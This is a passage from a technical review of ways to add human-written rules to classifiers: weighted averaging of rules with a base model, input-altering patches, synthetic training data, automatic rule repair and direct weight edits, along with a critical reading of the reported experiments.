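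∂L/∂θᵢ = (1 − α) · C_feedback · (1 − C_feedback) · fᵢ(x) · sim(xᵢ, x) · [ (1 − y)/(1 − C) − y/C ]

and the program moves θᵢ in the opposite direction. If the rule doesn't cover the case, fᵢ(x) is 0 and the weight stays where it is. If the rule covers the case, its weight rises when its class is right and falls when its class is wrong.

For example, the base classifier might get a positive case badly wrong, with C_hist = 0.02. One rule covers the case and correctly predicts the positive class. The example uses α = 0.3, a similarity of 1, a starting weight of 0 and a step size of 1.

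| Step | Weight θ | C_feedback | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.50 | 0.356 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.440 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.499 |
| 3 | 1.16 | 0.76 | 0.539 |

After the third step, C exceeds 0.5 and the rule overrides the base classifier. The program can adjust the base classifier's parameters at the same time or leave them fixed. If they stay fixed, setting α to 1 restores the old classifier exactly.

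The loss requires labelled cases, and Nikitin and Kaski don't say whether these come from the source or the target. The choice matters a great deal after a distribution shift. In film reviews, "unpredictable" is mostly praise, so the rule that treats it as negative would often be wrong, and training on film reviews could push the rule's weight below zero, which the formula allows. The rule would then count as evidence that a watch review is positive, the opposite of what the expert wrote.

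The cases that experts have just corrected are a better choice for setting the weights because they come from the target data. But an expert writes a rule to fit a particular case, so the rule will nearly always be right about that case, and its weight will rise even if it is wrong about most others. Setting reliable weights therefore requires some labelled target cases that did not prompt the rules, which means the method depends on label feedback as well as rule feedback.

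Nikitin and Kaski do not compare learned weights with equal ones. Karamanolakis and colleagues provide some evidence from six text datasets, on which they tested several methods of turning the same expert-written rules into training labels. The final classifiers averaged an F1 of 74.1 when every rule counted equally, 74.5 with Snorkel, which estimates a weight for each rule, and 76.8 with ASTRA, whose weights also vary from case to case. This suggests that varying a rule's influence between cases, as the similarity term is meant to do, may help more than giving each rule a single weight. However, ASTRA differs from the other methods in other respects too, and the tests involved no distribution shift.

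### What α allows the rules to change

Suppose the base classifier gives a positive case a probability of 0.02 and the rules give it 0.88. At α = 0.3, the average is

0.3 · 0.02 + 0.7 · 0.88 = 0.62

and the rules correct the error. At α = 0.5, the average is 0.45 and the error stands, although both classifiers have equal weight. At exactly 0.5, the prediction that lies further from 0.5 always prevails, and 0.02 is further away than 0.88. The switch comes at α = 0.44.

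Above 0.5, there are base predictions that no rule can override, however large its weight. C_feedback can't exceed 1, so the rules can turn a negative prediction into a positive one only if

α · C_hist + (1 − α) > 0.5, that is, C_hist > 1 − 1/(2α)

The same reasoning gives an upper limit of 1/(2α) for turning a positive prediction into a negative one.

| α | Average of 0.02 and 0.88 | Base predictions that rules can override |
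|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.62 | all |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | all, if C_feedback is further from 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.71 |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.41 to 0.59 |
| 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.47 to 0.53 |

In the study of product reviews, the best weight for the base classifier was about 0.85, which lets rules change the classification only when the classifier is nearly undecided. If the classifier gives the complaint "Unpredictable. Fast by noon, slow by bedtime" a probability of 0.55 of being positive, the rule with weight 2 lowers this to 0.49 and corrects the error. If the classifier gives it 0.80, the rule lowers this to 0.70, and the complaint is still classified as positive, however many further rules the expert writes.

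Nikitin and Kaski treat α as a constant set in advance and leave the choice of its value to future research. They list some alternatives, such as learning α along with the weights. Learning it from source data, which the base classifier already fits, would probably give a value close to 1.

Alternatively, α could vary from case to case. The program could rely more on the rules where the base classifier is uncertain, but this would not help with confident errors. It could also estimate how many source cases lie near each new case and rely more on the rules where there are few. This suits a covariate shift, such as the move from film reviews to watch reviews, but it would fail after a concept shift, such as a lender lowering its minimum age. A 22-year-old applicant would still resemble thousands of people in the old files, so the program would rely on the classifier, which learned the old policy.

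The last option is a two-sample test, a statistical check on whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. The program could lower α when the test finds a difference between source and target. A test on the inputs alone would also miss concept shift.

### Four clusters and simulated experts

Nikitin and Kaski first tried the method on artificial data. They generated 400 points with two features, x₁ and x₂, in four round clusters of 100 points each.

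| Centre of cluster (x₁, x₂) | Distribution | Class |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | source | 1 |
| (6, 0) | source | 0 |
| (6, 6) | target | 1 |
| (0, 6) | target | 0 |

The base classifier is a logistic regression, which separates two classes with a straight line. In the source data, points with a low x₁ belong to class 1 and points with a high x₁ to class 0, so the line runs roughly along x₁ = 3. In the target data, this relation is reversed. The base classifier correctly classified 99.5% of the source points and 0.5% of the target points.

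Nikitin and Kaski simulated each expert with a decision tree of random depth, from one to four questions. They fitted the tree to roughly 30% of the data from the mixture of source and target, using the CART algorithm, which grows a tree by choosing one question at a time. When the base classifier misclassified a case, the simulated expert checked whether its own tree got the case right. If so, it returned the tree as its rule. If not, it added the case to the data it had seen, grew a new tree and returned that. Each tree gives a class for every case, so its coverage is the whole dataset.

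For comparison, a second logistic regression received the right classes of misclassified cases as label feedback. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Simulated experts | Corrections | Rules: source | Rules: target | Labels: source | Labels: target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 70.5 | 50.0 | 96.5 | 49.5 |
| 5 | 33 | 96.0 | 47.0 | 97.5 | 49.5 |
| 10 | 67 | 99.0 | 65.0 | 28.0 | 50.0 |
| 20 | 133 | 100 | 45.0 | 1.5 | 78.0 |
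| 30 | 241 | 99.5 | 56.5 | 0 | 100 |
| 40 | 288 | 100 | 88.0 | 0 | 100 |
| 50 | 385 | 100 | 81.0 | 0 | 100 |

The main text of the paper gives only the result for 40 experts, with rule feedback scoring 94% over both distributions and label feedback 50%. The 94% score is the best of the seven results for rules. Adding experts did not steadily improve accuracy on the target, which fell from 65% with 10 experts to 45% with 20. Nikitin and Kaski do not report how much the figures vary between runs, so part of this may be chance.

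On the target alone, label feedback did better than rule feedback in five of the seven rows, and it reached 100% with 30 or more experts. Rule feedback did better on the source only with ten or more experts, when it kept at least 99% of the source predictions correct while label feedback eventually reversed all of them. With a single expert, rule feedback cut source accuracy from 99.5% to 70.5%, and with five it was still slightly behind label feedback.

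This reversal follows from the arrangement of the clusters. They form an XOR pattern (short for "exclusive or"), in which a point belongs to class 1 if both features are low or both are high, but not if only one is high. A logistic regression predicts class 1 where w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above 0. To classify all four centres correctly, it would need

b > 0 and 6w₁ + 6w₂ + b > 0 for class 1

6w₁ + b < 0 and 6w₂ + b < 0 for class 0

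Adding the first two conditions gives 6w₁ + 6w₂ + 2b > 0, and adding the last two gives 6w₁ + 6w₂ + 2b < 0, which is a contradiction. A straight line can separate at most one cluster from the other three, so any logistic regression on these two features can score at most about 75% over both distributions. Label feedback came close to this limit, at 73% with one expert and 73.5% with five, and beat rule feedback in both cases.

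With more labels, the logistic regression could fit one distribution only by fitting the other badly. If the two classes are equally common in each distribution, the best fit to the pooled data ignores x₂, and whichever distribution has more labels determines the sign of the weight on x₁. This produces the 0% and 100% in the lower rows. The reversal had already begun with 67 corrections, fewer than the 200 source points, so each correction seems to have counted for more than one source point. Nikitin and Kaski don't explain how they added the labels to the training data.

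The rules didn't face this limit because a decision tree with two questions can represent an XOR pattern. The experiment therefore compares a flexible model with a linear one as much as it compares rules with labels. A fair test would give the labels to a model that can also fit the pattern, such as a logistic regression with one added feature, (x₁ − 3)(x₂ − 3). This feature equals 9 at both centres of class 1 and −9 at both centres of class 0, so the model could learn all four clusters from labels.

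Even with a linear model, a developer could avoid mixing distributions that disagree. *Reweighting for Transfer Classification* (2026) includes a simulation in which the source and target data conflict. Pooling their labels caused persistent errors on the target. Cross-validation, a check on held-out data, was then used to set how the two were combined, and it selected target data alone in all 100 repetitions. In the four-cluster example, a developer could keep the old classifier for points with a low x₂ and train a new one for points with a high x₂. Together, the two logistic regressions would fit all four clusters, which a single one cannot do.

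The simulated experts also had an unusual amount of information. If each had seen 30% of 400 points, it knew the right class of about 120, about half of them from the target. Forty such experts would together have seen nearly every point. This assumption is reasonable in one respect, since a company asks experts for help because they know the new cases. But the simulation therefore tests only whether the formula can pass on knowledge that the experts have, not whether real experts have it.

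In another respect, the simulation may have made the experts too weak. Any single question about x₁ or x₂ divides an XOR pattern into two parts that each contain as many points of class 1 as of class 0. CART chooses its first question by how well that question alone separates the classes, so here chance variation determines the choice. A poor first question can prevent a tree of depth two from capturing the pattern. About a quarter of the simulated experts were trees of depth one, which can't capture it at all. These limits could explain some of the uneven results, and they are a reason to expect more from people, who can recognise the four clusters by sight.

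### Ten people on the four clusters

Nikitin and Kaski repeated the experiment with ten people on data from the same process. After seeing between 1% and 10% of the data, each participant wrote a rule for telling the two classes apart. They then received cases that the base classifier had misclassified. For each case, they could resubmit their earlier rule or, if it got the case wrong, revise it. The base classifier alone was 100% accurate on the source data and 0% accurate on the target data.

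| Person | Share of data seen | Corrections | Accuracy on source | Accuracy on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 | 96.8% | 99.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 10 | 99.5% | 100% |
| 2 | 10% | 9 | 98.0% | 100% |
| 3 | 3% | 8 | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| 4 | 1% | 9 | 99.5% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 1% | 9 | 100% | 47.0% |
| 6 | 3% | 9 | 99.0% | 98.5% |
| 7 | 3% | 9 | 98.5% | 100% |
| 8 | 1% | 10 | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 9 | 3% | 10 | 98.0% | 50.0% |
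| All ten, rules | – | – | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| All ten, labels | – | – | 0.5% | 99.5% |

(The paper's table of participants lists person 8 twice and omits person 9, so the share and number of corrections for person 9 come from the second entry.)

Seven of the ten people supplied rules that worked almost perfectly on both distributions. The other three people's rules largely failed on the target distribution. The rules from persons 5 and 9 classified about half of the target data correctly, presumably one of the two clusters, and person 4's rules hardly changed the base classifier's predictions on that data.

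Experience probably played a part. All three people who had seen 10% of the data succeeded, while two of the three who had seen 1% failed. If there were 400 points, as in the simulation, 1% would be four points, and four random points would come from four different clusters less than one time in ten. Nikitin and Kaski observed that people with little experience tended to write overcomplicated rules and revise them often, while those with more experience wrote simple, precise ones. Most rules had a depth of two, which the XOR pattern requires, as in "if x₁ is above 3 and x₂ is above 3, then class 1".

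Person 4's result is still hard to explain. Nine corrections on target cases should have shown this person that the old pattern no longer held. The paper doesn't include the rules, so a reader can't tell whether the person failed to find the new pattern or the learned weights were too small for the rules to have any effect.

The value of α is also unclear. The text gives 0.5, while the table of results gives 0.3. If the base classifier's output is 0.02 for a target point of class 1, then at α = 0.3 the rules have to reach a probability of 0.71, which takes a sum of about 0.9. At α = 0.5 they have to reach 0.98, which takes a sum of about 3.9. Rules with moderate weights would therefore correct such errors at one setting and leave them at the other. (The table also gives the combined accuracy for all ten people as 0.743, which can't be right if the two parts are 0.995 and 0.998. The row above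 has the same 0.743, so this is probably a copying error.)

Although three people's rules failed on their own, all ten sets pooled together reached 99.8% on the target, about as high as the best individual sets. This supports treating rules as weak learners, because nobody had to identify and remove the poor rules. Ten simulated experts did much worse than the people, reaching only 65% on the target, although each had seen a larger share of the data than any of the people.

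Label feedback scored 99.5% on the target, about the same as rules, and again lost accuracy on the source. The objection to the linear baseline applies here too, so the study doesn't show that rules beat labels. Most participants could, however, state a pattern that was absent from the base classifier's training data. The weighted average added this pattern to the classifier with at most ten corrections per person and almost no loss of accuracy on the old data. That is useful to a company that handles old and new cases at the same time. But the pattern was unusually easy to put into words, since it involved only two features and four well-separated groups.

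### Product reviews

Nikitin and Kaski's study, which applied a film-review classifier to product reviews, is closer to practice. The classifier was again a logistic regression, and the new reviews covered 25 topics, including music, electronics, groceries and software. The ten participants saw one review at a time, with its correct and predicted classes, and wrote a rule that would help predict the correct one. They wrote 139 rules for the positive class and 142 for the negative.

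The study compared four classifiers on each topic: the film classifier alone, the film classifier with label feedback, the film classifier with rule feedback, and a logistic regression trained on reviews from the topic itself. According to the main text, rule feedback was more accurate than no feedback or label feedback on most topics. The appendix makes a weaker claim, that rule feedback was no worse than label feedback on most topics, and better than all three alternatives on four topics, for a certain value of α. On jewellery and watches, for example, rule feedback beat even the classifier trained on that topic.

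The comparison with the classifier without feedback is weaker because the result is reported "for a certain value of α". At α = 1, the combined classifier is the same as the film classifier, so the best result over all values of α can't be worse than the film classifier's, even if every rule is useless. With many values to choose from, chance alone will often make one look slightly better. Measuring the real gain would require choosing α on some reviews and testing it on others.

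However, the best values were close to each other across topics, which pure chance would be less likely to produce. This suggests that a company could choose α on topics where it has labels and use the same value on a new one. The best values were about 0.85, which means that these rules were worth following only where the film classifier was nearly undecided. This is probably because many of the rules checked for a single phrase, while the logistic regression weighs all the words in a review.

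A high α also limits how much the rules can improve accuracy. Suppose 10% of the reviews in a topic receive a base prediction between 0.41 and 0.59, and the film classifier labels half of them correctly. Perfect rules would then raise accuracy by at most five percentage points, however many mistakes the classifier makes on the other reviews.

The label baseline may have had a different handicap. If it used only the labels of misclassified reviews, its sample did not represent the topic. Song, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Is user feedback always informative?*, studied this problem with artificial clusters and images. In the artificial example, a classifier's accuracy fell from 98.5% on the source to 76.4% on the target. Adapting it with labels for randomly chosen target cases raised accuracy to 91.7%, but using labels for misclassified target cases alone raised it only to 88.1%. The misclassified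 cases lay towards one side of each class, and training on them put the boundary between the classes in the wrong place.

In one image test by Song and colleagues, average accuracy was 67.6% with labels on randomly chosen images and 64.5% with labels on errors. Accuracy with labels on errors rose to 72.0% when they added unlabelled images to each round of training, choosing ones that the model confidently placed in the same classes as the corrected images. A company that collects corrections from users could try the same remedy before concluding that labels don't work. The four-cluster study doesn't have this problem, because its base classifier misclassified nearly all the target data, so the errors were a fair sample.

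The two kinds of feedback are also hard to compare because they take different amounts of effort. People in the review study saw the right class before they wrote each rule, so every rule came with a label and took extra time. If writing a rule took one minute, the 281 rules took about four hours and 40 minutes. At 6.6 seconds per label, the speed that Chen, Bai and colleagues assumed for heart disease cases, people could produce about 2,550 labels in that time. Reading a review may take longer, but even at 30 seconds per label, they could produce twice as many labels as rules.

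The 2021 experiments show that a weighted average can incorporate imperfect rules from several people, and that such rules probably help a little on unfamiliar product reviews. They don't show whether an hour of writing rules improves a classifier more than an hour of labelling, because Nikitin and Kaski report no times for either. Nikitin and Kaski extended the work to a system that predicts faults in workstations in *Human-in-the-Loop Large-Scale Predictive Maintenance of Workstations* (2022). Nikitin's doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic Methods for Predictive Maintenance and Beyond* (2024), describes the lack of methods for using experts' explicit feedback as "resolved" by the 2021 work, which is a broader claim than the experiments support.

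## Other ways to apply an edited rule

Instead of averaging rules with the base classifier, a developer can apply a correction by changing the case before classification, the training data, the rules themselves, or the weights of a neural network. These options differ in how soon the correction takes effect and what else changes.

### Changing the input

A lender that changes its policy today can't wait for new training data. *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations* (Daly, Mattetti and colleagues, 2021) presents Overlay, a method for such situations. Overlay leaves the classifier unchanged and alters some of the applications before the classifier receives them.

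Overlay starts from if-then rules that a program has learned by imitating the classifier. The expert sees each prediction with the rule that explains it, and can edit the rule. Suppose a rule approves applicants who are over 26, earn more than 50,000 and have a master's degree, and she raises the age limit to 30. The edited rule no longer approves applicants aged 27 to 30 who meet the other two conditions. If the classifier approves one of these applicants, aged 28, Overlay changes the age to 25, one year below the old limit, resubmits the application and uses the classifier's second answer as the decision.

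If the expert instead lowers the limit from 30 to 26, Overlay changes the 28-year-old's age to 31 in the data it gives the classifier. It does this so that the classifier can still refuse the loan because of debts or other facts that the rule doesn't mention. A program that only followed the rule would approve the loan. Daly and colleagues call this a soft constraint. They also offer a hard constraint, for legal requirements for example, in which Overlay returns the class it derives from the edited rule, whatever the classifier predicts.

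The soft version fails if the classifier never relied on the age limit. The expert's starting rule only approximates the classifier, which is a logistic regression in all of Daly and colleagues' experiments. A logistic regression computes a weighted sum of features and has no such limits. If each year of age adds 0.05 to the sum, submitting 28 as 25 lowers it by 0.15. This turns an approval into a refusal only if the classifier gave approval a probability between 0.50 and 0.54. An applicant at 0.80 drops to 0.77 and still gets the loan. If the classifier uses only income and debts, Overlay changes nothing.

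Edits to categories cause a different problem. If the expert replaces "master's degree" with "doctorate" in the clause, Overlay submits people with doctorates as if they had master's degrees, which is reasonable. But it submits people with master's degrees under another level of education chosen at random, so two identical applicants could receive different decisions.

When a case satisfies the old clause but not the new one, the hard version of Overlay assigns it the opposite class, which may not be what the expert intended. If she adds an age limit, she probably does want this. But if she adds the condition that the applicant works in sales, Overlay refuses everyone who met the old clause and works elsewhere, although she may have meant only that this rule should no longer decide their cases.

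Daly and colleagues tested Overlay on four datasets with a simulated expert, whose rules a program had learned from all the labelled data, including the 20% reserved for testing. The base classifier started with 20% of the data, and the expert supplied its own rule wherever the classifier's rule differed. The soft version improved accuracy between retrainings and usually did better than the hard version. The exception was tic-tac-toe, where the rules of the game determine the right class and the expert's rules were 99% accurate.

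In a second experiment, the classifier inside Overlay was not trained further, while the classifier used for comparison was. This made little difference on a dataset of banknotes, but on tic-tac-toe the comparison classifier began to outperform Overlay after one retraining.

The third experiment compared rules with labels, starting in both cases from a classifier trained on only 2% of the data, or about 11 of the 569 breast cancer cases. The labels came from active learning, in which a program requests labels for the cases the classifier is least sure of, and the classifier was retrained after every ten. Active learning soon overtook soft Overlay, but hard Overlay rapidly outperformed active learning. Daly and colleagues conclude that feedback in the form of rules can have more effect than simple labelling. However, the set-up heavily favours rules. Each rule summarised the whole dataset,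 whereas a label covered only one case, and hard Overlay was in effect replacing a nearly untrained classifier with finished rules that were 90% to 99% accurate.

All three experiments also drew their training and test cases from the same shuffled data, so they simulated a shortage of data and not the change of policy that motivated the method. Daly and colleagues recommend Overlay for small adjustments, such as a new age limit, and regard it as a patch until retraining incorporates the change. They suggest that developers could use a growing gap between the soft and hard predictions to decide when to retrain.

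### Changing the training data

The same four researchers, with two others, went on to build FROTE. Their concern was that patches accumulate until the system is hard to maintain, and that altering inputs adds delay. FROTE changes the training data so that the retrained model follows the rules without a patch. The learning algorithm stays fixed, and FROTE treats it as a black box. Alkan and colleagues define the goal as minimising a sum of two kinds of error:

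J = Σᵣ P(rule r covers x) · Dᵣ + P(no rule covers x) · E

Dᵣ is the average disagreement between the model and rule r on the cases the rule covers. E is the model's error on all other cases, measured against their original labels. Results appear as a combined score, 1 − J. For example, if the rules cover 20% of cases, and the model agrees with them on 90% of those and scores 0.95 on the rest, the combined score is 0.2 · 0.90 + 0.8 · 0.95 = 0.94.

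FROTE works in a loop:

1. It finds the training cases that contradict a rule. If the user permits changes to existing data, it relabels or removes them.
2. It picks training cases that a rule covers. If there are fewer than six, it drops conditions from the rule until enough cases fit.
3. For each case it picks, it takes one of the five nearest neighbours under the same rule and creates an artificial case between the two. The artificial case must satisfy the rule's full clause, and it gets the rule's class.
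4. It retrains the model with the artificial cases included. If J falls, it keeps them. Otherwise it throws them away.
5. It goes back to step 2 until it reaches a limit, which in most of the experiments was 200 rounds or artificial cases amounting to half the original data.

Suppose the lender's new rule refuses applicants aged 27 to 30 who earn over 50,000 and have a master's degree. FROTE might pick an applicant aged 27 with an income of 60,000 and a neighbour aged 30 with an income of 80,000. It could then create an artificial applicant two fifths of the way from the first to the second, aged 28.2 with an income of 68,000, and label that applicant as a refusal. For categorical features, it uses the most common value among the neighbours.

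Adding artificial cases worked better than relabelling alone for every dataset and model, and it helped most where the training data contained few or no cases that the rules covered. Linear models needed many more artificial cases. On Adult, a dataset about people's incomes, FROTE added artificial cases equal to 36% of the data for a logistic regression and 0.5% for a random forest. Performance on cases outside the rules usually suffered little. For a logistic regression on wine quality, average agreement with the rules rose by 0.35, while F1 on the other cases fell by 0.02.

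In these experiments, Alkan and colleagues took rules that described a trained model and altered them at random. They reversed an operator, for example from "at most" to "at least", changed the value in the same condition, and added a condition from another rule. No expert wrote or edited the rules. The combined score counted agreement with the altered rules as success. This measures whether the retrained model follows those rules, but a high score doesn't mean that its predictions are true.

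Alkan and colleagues compared FROTE with both versions of Overlay, using three altered rules at a time. The average changes in the combined score were:

| Data | Model | Soft Overlay | Hard Overlay | FROTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Logistic regression | −0.008 | −0.237 | +0.030 |
| Breast cancer | Random forest | +0.001 | −0.215 | +0.041 |
| Breast cancer | Gradient boosting | +0.006 | −0.207 | +0.033 |
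| Mushrooms | Logistic regression | +0.001 | −0.158 | +0.014 |
| Mushrooms | Random forest | +0.001 | −0.153 | +0.009 |
| Mushrooms | Gradient boosting | −0.017 | −0.150 | +0.009 |
| Adult | Logistic regression | −0.015 | −0.107 | +0.025 |
| Adult | Random forest | +0.114 | −0.121 | +0.036 |
| Adult | Gradient boosting | +0.102 | −0.018 | +0.240 |

FROTE came first in eight of the nine comparisons. Soft Overlay did better with a random forest on Adult, an exception that the paper's text doesn't mention.

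Hard Overlay scored worst, which is odd because it is supposed to apply the rules' own classes, and agreement with the rules raises the score. The paper's supplement reports the two parts of the score separately for breast cancer and mushrooms. Hard Overlay increased agreement with the rules by 0.02 to 0.07 on breast cancer and by about 0.20 on mushrooms. But F1 on the cases that no rule covered fell by about 0.3 on breast cancer and 0.17 on mushrooms.

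Alkan and colleagues attribute this drop to rules that differ too much from the underlying model, but a more specific cause may be how Overlay treats narrowed clauses. For example, reversing the operator in "if age is at most 30, then refuse" makes the rule refuse people aged 30 or more. An applicant of 25 satisfies the old clause but not the new one, so hard Overlay assigns the opposite class and approves the loan. But no rule now covers this applicant, so the combined score still treats the original label, probably a refusal, as correct. Reversing an operator puts a large share of cases in this position. The drop therefore seems to come from the classes that Overlay assigns outside the new rules, so it isn't evidence against following the rules where they apply.

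The comparison lacks a simpler baseline that returns the rule's class for cases the rule covers and the old model's prediction for all others. This baseline would agree with the rules 100% of the time and leave F1 unchanged outside them. FROTE could beat it only by improving predictions outside the rules, where its average effect in the experiments was close to zero or slightly negative. The case for retraining therefore depends on other advantages, such as having one model to maintain, or on the hope that the model will learn from the rules about cases just outside them.

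In one small test, Alkan and colleagues gave FROTE a single rule but kept the original labels as the right answers, to imitate an expert who is wrong. The training data contained no cases covered by the rule. They varied the probability with which artificial cases received the rule's class. On mushrooms, accuracy on the covered cases rose by 0.25 at a probability of 0.8 and by 0.17 at a probability of 1. On wine quality, it rose by 0.45 at 0.6 and by 0.34 at 1, although the combined score fell slightly at every setting. On breast cancer, the differences were negligible. Results varied a great deal between runs, but they favour letting an expert express doubt. Even a supposedly wrong rule helped, perhaps only because the model did so poorly in a region where it had no data.

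### Repairing the rules from labelled examples

Overlay and FROTE treat the edited rule as correct. Li, Gilad and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data*, instead assume that the rules contain errors and use a few labelled examples to repair them. Their rules are labelling functions, small programs that each return a class for a text or abstain. The method changes the rules but not the system, such as Snorkel, that combines their outputs into labels.

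In one example, a labelling function marks every product review containing "star" or "stars" as positive. Another marks reviews containing "poorly", "useless", "horrible" or "money" as negative. A complaint that begins "one star" therefore counts as positive, and a glowing review that calls a pool "the best money" ever spent counts as negative.

Li and colleagues' program, RuleCleaner, first decides which outputs on the labelled examples to change. It looks for the smallest number of changes that meets three conditions:

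- Enough functions return a class for each example, and don't abstain.
- Enough of the classes that each example receives are correct.
- Each function is correct on enough of the examples for which it returns a class.

The user chooses what percentage counts as "enough", and Li and colleagues recommend about 70% for all three conditions. Because the conditions allow some errors, RuleCleaner doesn't have to make every function fit every example.

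It then looks for words that produce the chosen changes. Suppose four examples contain "star" or "stars". Two begin with "five stars" and are positive, and two begin with "one star" and are negative. RuleCleaner scores each possible split by its impurity, which for a group of examples is

G = 1 − Σ p²

where p is the share of the group in each class and the sum runs over the classes. A group with only one class has an impurity of 0. The word "one" separates the four reviews perfectly, so the impurity is 0 on both sides. The word "dark", which occurs in one of the complaints, leaves a group of two positive reviews and one negative. Its impurity is 1 − (4/9 + 1/9) = 4/9, and the average over all four reviews is 1/3. RuleCleaner chooses "one", and the repaired function marks reviews that contain both "star" and "one" as negative.

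This has the same form as a ripple-down rule, with an exception beneath the original condition, but a program picks the distinguishing word and may choose badly. To repair the "money" function, RuleCleaner took "yes" from the pool review, which begins "yes, get it!", and made it the exception. The function would now count "yes, it really is useless" as praise. An expert probably wouldn't have chosen that word. Any two texts that differ in at least one word can be separated this way, so the program will always find some repair, even if a label is wrong.

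The repairs nevertheless improved accuracy on eight of nine datasets, using at most 150 labelled examples per dataset. The system had got half of the examples in each sample wrong. A company would first have to find those errors, so it might need to label more examples than the sample contains.

The gains also depended on how the system combined the functions. The repairs raised the score of a simple majority vote only from 68.5% to 69.0%. They mostly helped three statistical methods that had done worse than the vote. Those methods averaged 53.8%, 56.6% and 61.9% before the repairs and between 67.2% and 69.3% afterwards.

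Li and colleagues also asked language models to label the texts directly, without any rules. GPT-4o was the most accurate on six of the seven datasets, at a cost of about $254. The exception was relations between chemicals and proteins, where it scored 27.4% and the repaired rules scored 37.9%. A company that mainly wants accurate labels may do better without labelling functions. Labelling functions are still faster, and people can read them, but repairs make them harder to read. On news articles, the average keyword rule became a tree about 7.5 levels deep after repair with 20 examples, and 11.5 levels deep with 40.

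### Editing the network's weights

Keyword rules suit text, but nobody can write a useful clause about the pixels an image classifier receives. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2021) lets the user demonstrate the correction with a pair of pictures. The correction makes the network process one concept as it already processes another, for example a snowy road as an ordinary road. Unlike a rule that assigns a class when certain conditions hold, it doesn't require the user to name a class.

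To make the edit, Santurkar and colleagues took a photograph of a police van, marked the road and pasted snow over it. They ran both versions through the network and looked at one layer. At each place in the image, the layer turns a list of numbers, which they call a key, into another list, the value. They changed only that layer's weights, so that the keys from the snowy road produce the values from the original road.

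For a linear layer with weights W, the value for a key k is Wk. To make the key k* produce the value v*, the simplest change is

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*) · k*ᵀ / (k*ᵀk*)

Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*. For a key at right angles to k*, the added term is zero and the output stays the same. In a layer with two-number keys that initially passes its input on unchanged, let (1, 0) stand for snow and (0, 1) for road. The edit gives

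W′ = [0 0; 1 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Now snow and road both produce (0, 1), and the rest of the network can't tell them apart.

Real concepts are rarely at right angles, so the full method, which Santurkar and colleagues adapted from earlier work on image generators, chooses a direction that least disturbs the keys the layer usually receives. For layers that aren't linear, it searches for the change numerically.

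Santurkar and colleagues tested the edit on real photographs of vehicles in snow, with a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Errors fell for several kinds of vehicle, although the edit was made from a single example, a police van with artificial snow. Fine-tuning (further training on labelled examples) on the same picture alone didn't improve accuracy. The edit applies to snow wherever it appears, including in classes such as "ski", where snow may be useful evidence. On 246 test images that contained snow, accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a net loss of three correct predictions. The drop is small, but Santurkar and colleagues warn that the edit would be inappropriate if some class depended on snow.

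Santurkar and colleagues also tested editing on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When someone attaches a note with the word "iPod" to a teapot, CLIP classifies the teapot as an iPod. They edited the network so that it processes the written word as a blank area, which corrected all of these errors in the test. Fine-tuning also corrected many of them, but it caused other problems. For example, the model began to associate the word "iPod" with the class of the training picture, or became less accurate on real iPods.

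In a larger test with artificially altered images, Santurkar and colleagues made each edit with a few pictures from one class. With three pictures, the edits often reduced errors in other classes by more than 20 percentage points, while fine-tuning usually caused more errors in those classes than it corrected. This supports the claim that an edit changes how the network handles a concept, not just how it classifies the pictures used to make the edit. The claim that one example is enough needs qualifying, though, because someone also has to choose the layer and other settings, and in this test the researchers used 30% of the remaining altered images to do so.

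A weight edit is harder to inspect than a written rule. An expert can read the clause "contains 'unpredictable'" and count the cases it covers. A weight edit for "snow" applies to whatever produces similar keys inside the network, and a developer can find out what that includes only by running images through the edited model.

### Rules that contradict each other

When several experts contribute, some of their rules will disagree, and FROTE can't start until someone has resolved these conflicts. Suppose the watch company has rule A, "if a review contains 'unpredictable', then it is negative", and a second expert adds rule B, "if a review contains 'perfect time', then it is positive". Both rules cover two of the watch reviews:

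- Review 4, from a satisfied customer: "In an unpredictable world, it keeps perfect time."
- Review 11, a complaint: "Unpredictable: perfect time on Monday, ten minutes slow by Friday."

The three remedies that Alkan and colleagues allow give different results here. If the company removes the shared cases from both rules, A applies to reviews with "unpredictable" but not "perfect time", and B to those with "perfect time" but not "unpredictable". Neither rule then covers review 4 or 11, so the model falls back on what it learned from film reviews, where "unpredictable" is mostly praise. It will probably get review 4 right and review 11 wrong.

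The company could also write a third rule for the overlap that gives each class a probability of 50%. FROTE would then label about half of the artificial reviews there as positive and half as negative. This favors neither expert, but it doesn't determine how either review should be classified. The last option is to ask the experts to agree. This takes more of their time, but it is the only option that brings in new information. For example, one of them may notice the word "slow" when they look at the two reviews together.

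Conflicts of this kind are common because they require only that a case could satisfy both clauses, even if no such case has occurred. A text can contain almost any two words, so nearly every single-word rule for one class conflicts with every single-word rule for the other. The 139 positive and 142 negative rules from Nikitin and Kaski's product-review study could form up to 19,738 conflicting pairs. Clauses about numbers and categories overlap less easily, but Alkan and colleagues still sometimes couldn't find 15 or 20 compatible rules among 500.

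Belief change theory, a branch of logic, deals with the same problem in general terms. It studies how to accept new information while giving up as little as possible of what one already believes. Rago and Martinez (2024), in *Advancing Interactive Explainable AI via Belief Change Theory*, apply it to rule feedback. They describe a classifier by a set that contains general rules and individual cases with known classes. The expert's feedback is one new rule. They then consider which requirements, or postulates, a revision of the set should satisfy:

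- Success: the revised set gives the new rule's class to every case that the rule covers.
- Inclusion: the revised set contains only old rules and the new one.
- Consistency: no possible case receives incompatible classes.
- Relevance: an old rule may disappear only if it contributes to a conflict.
- Uniformity: two corrections that conflict with exactly the same parts of the old set leave the same parts in place.

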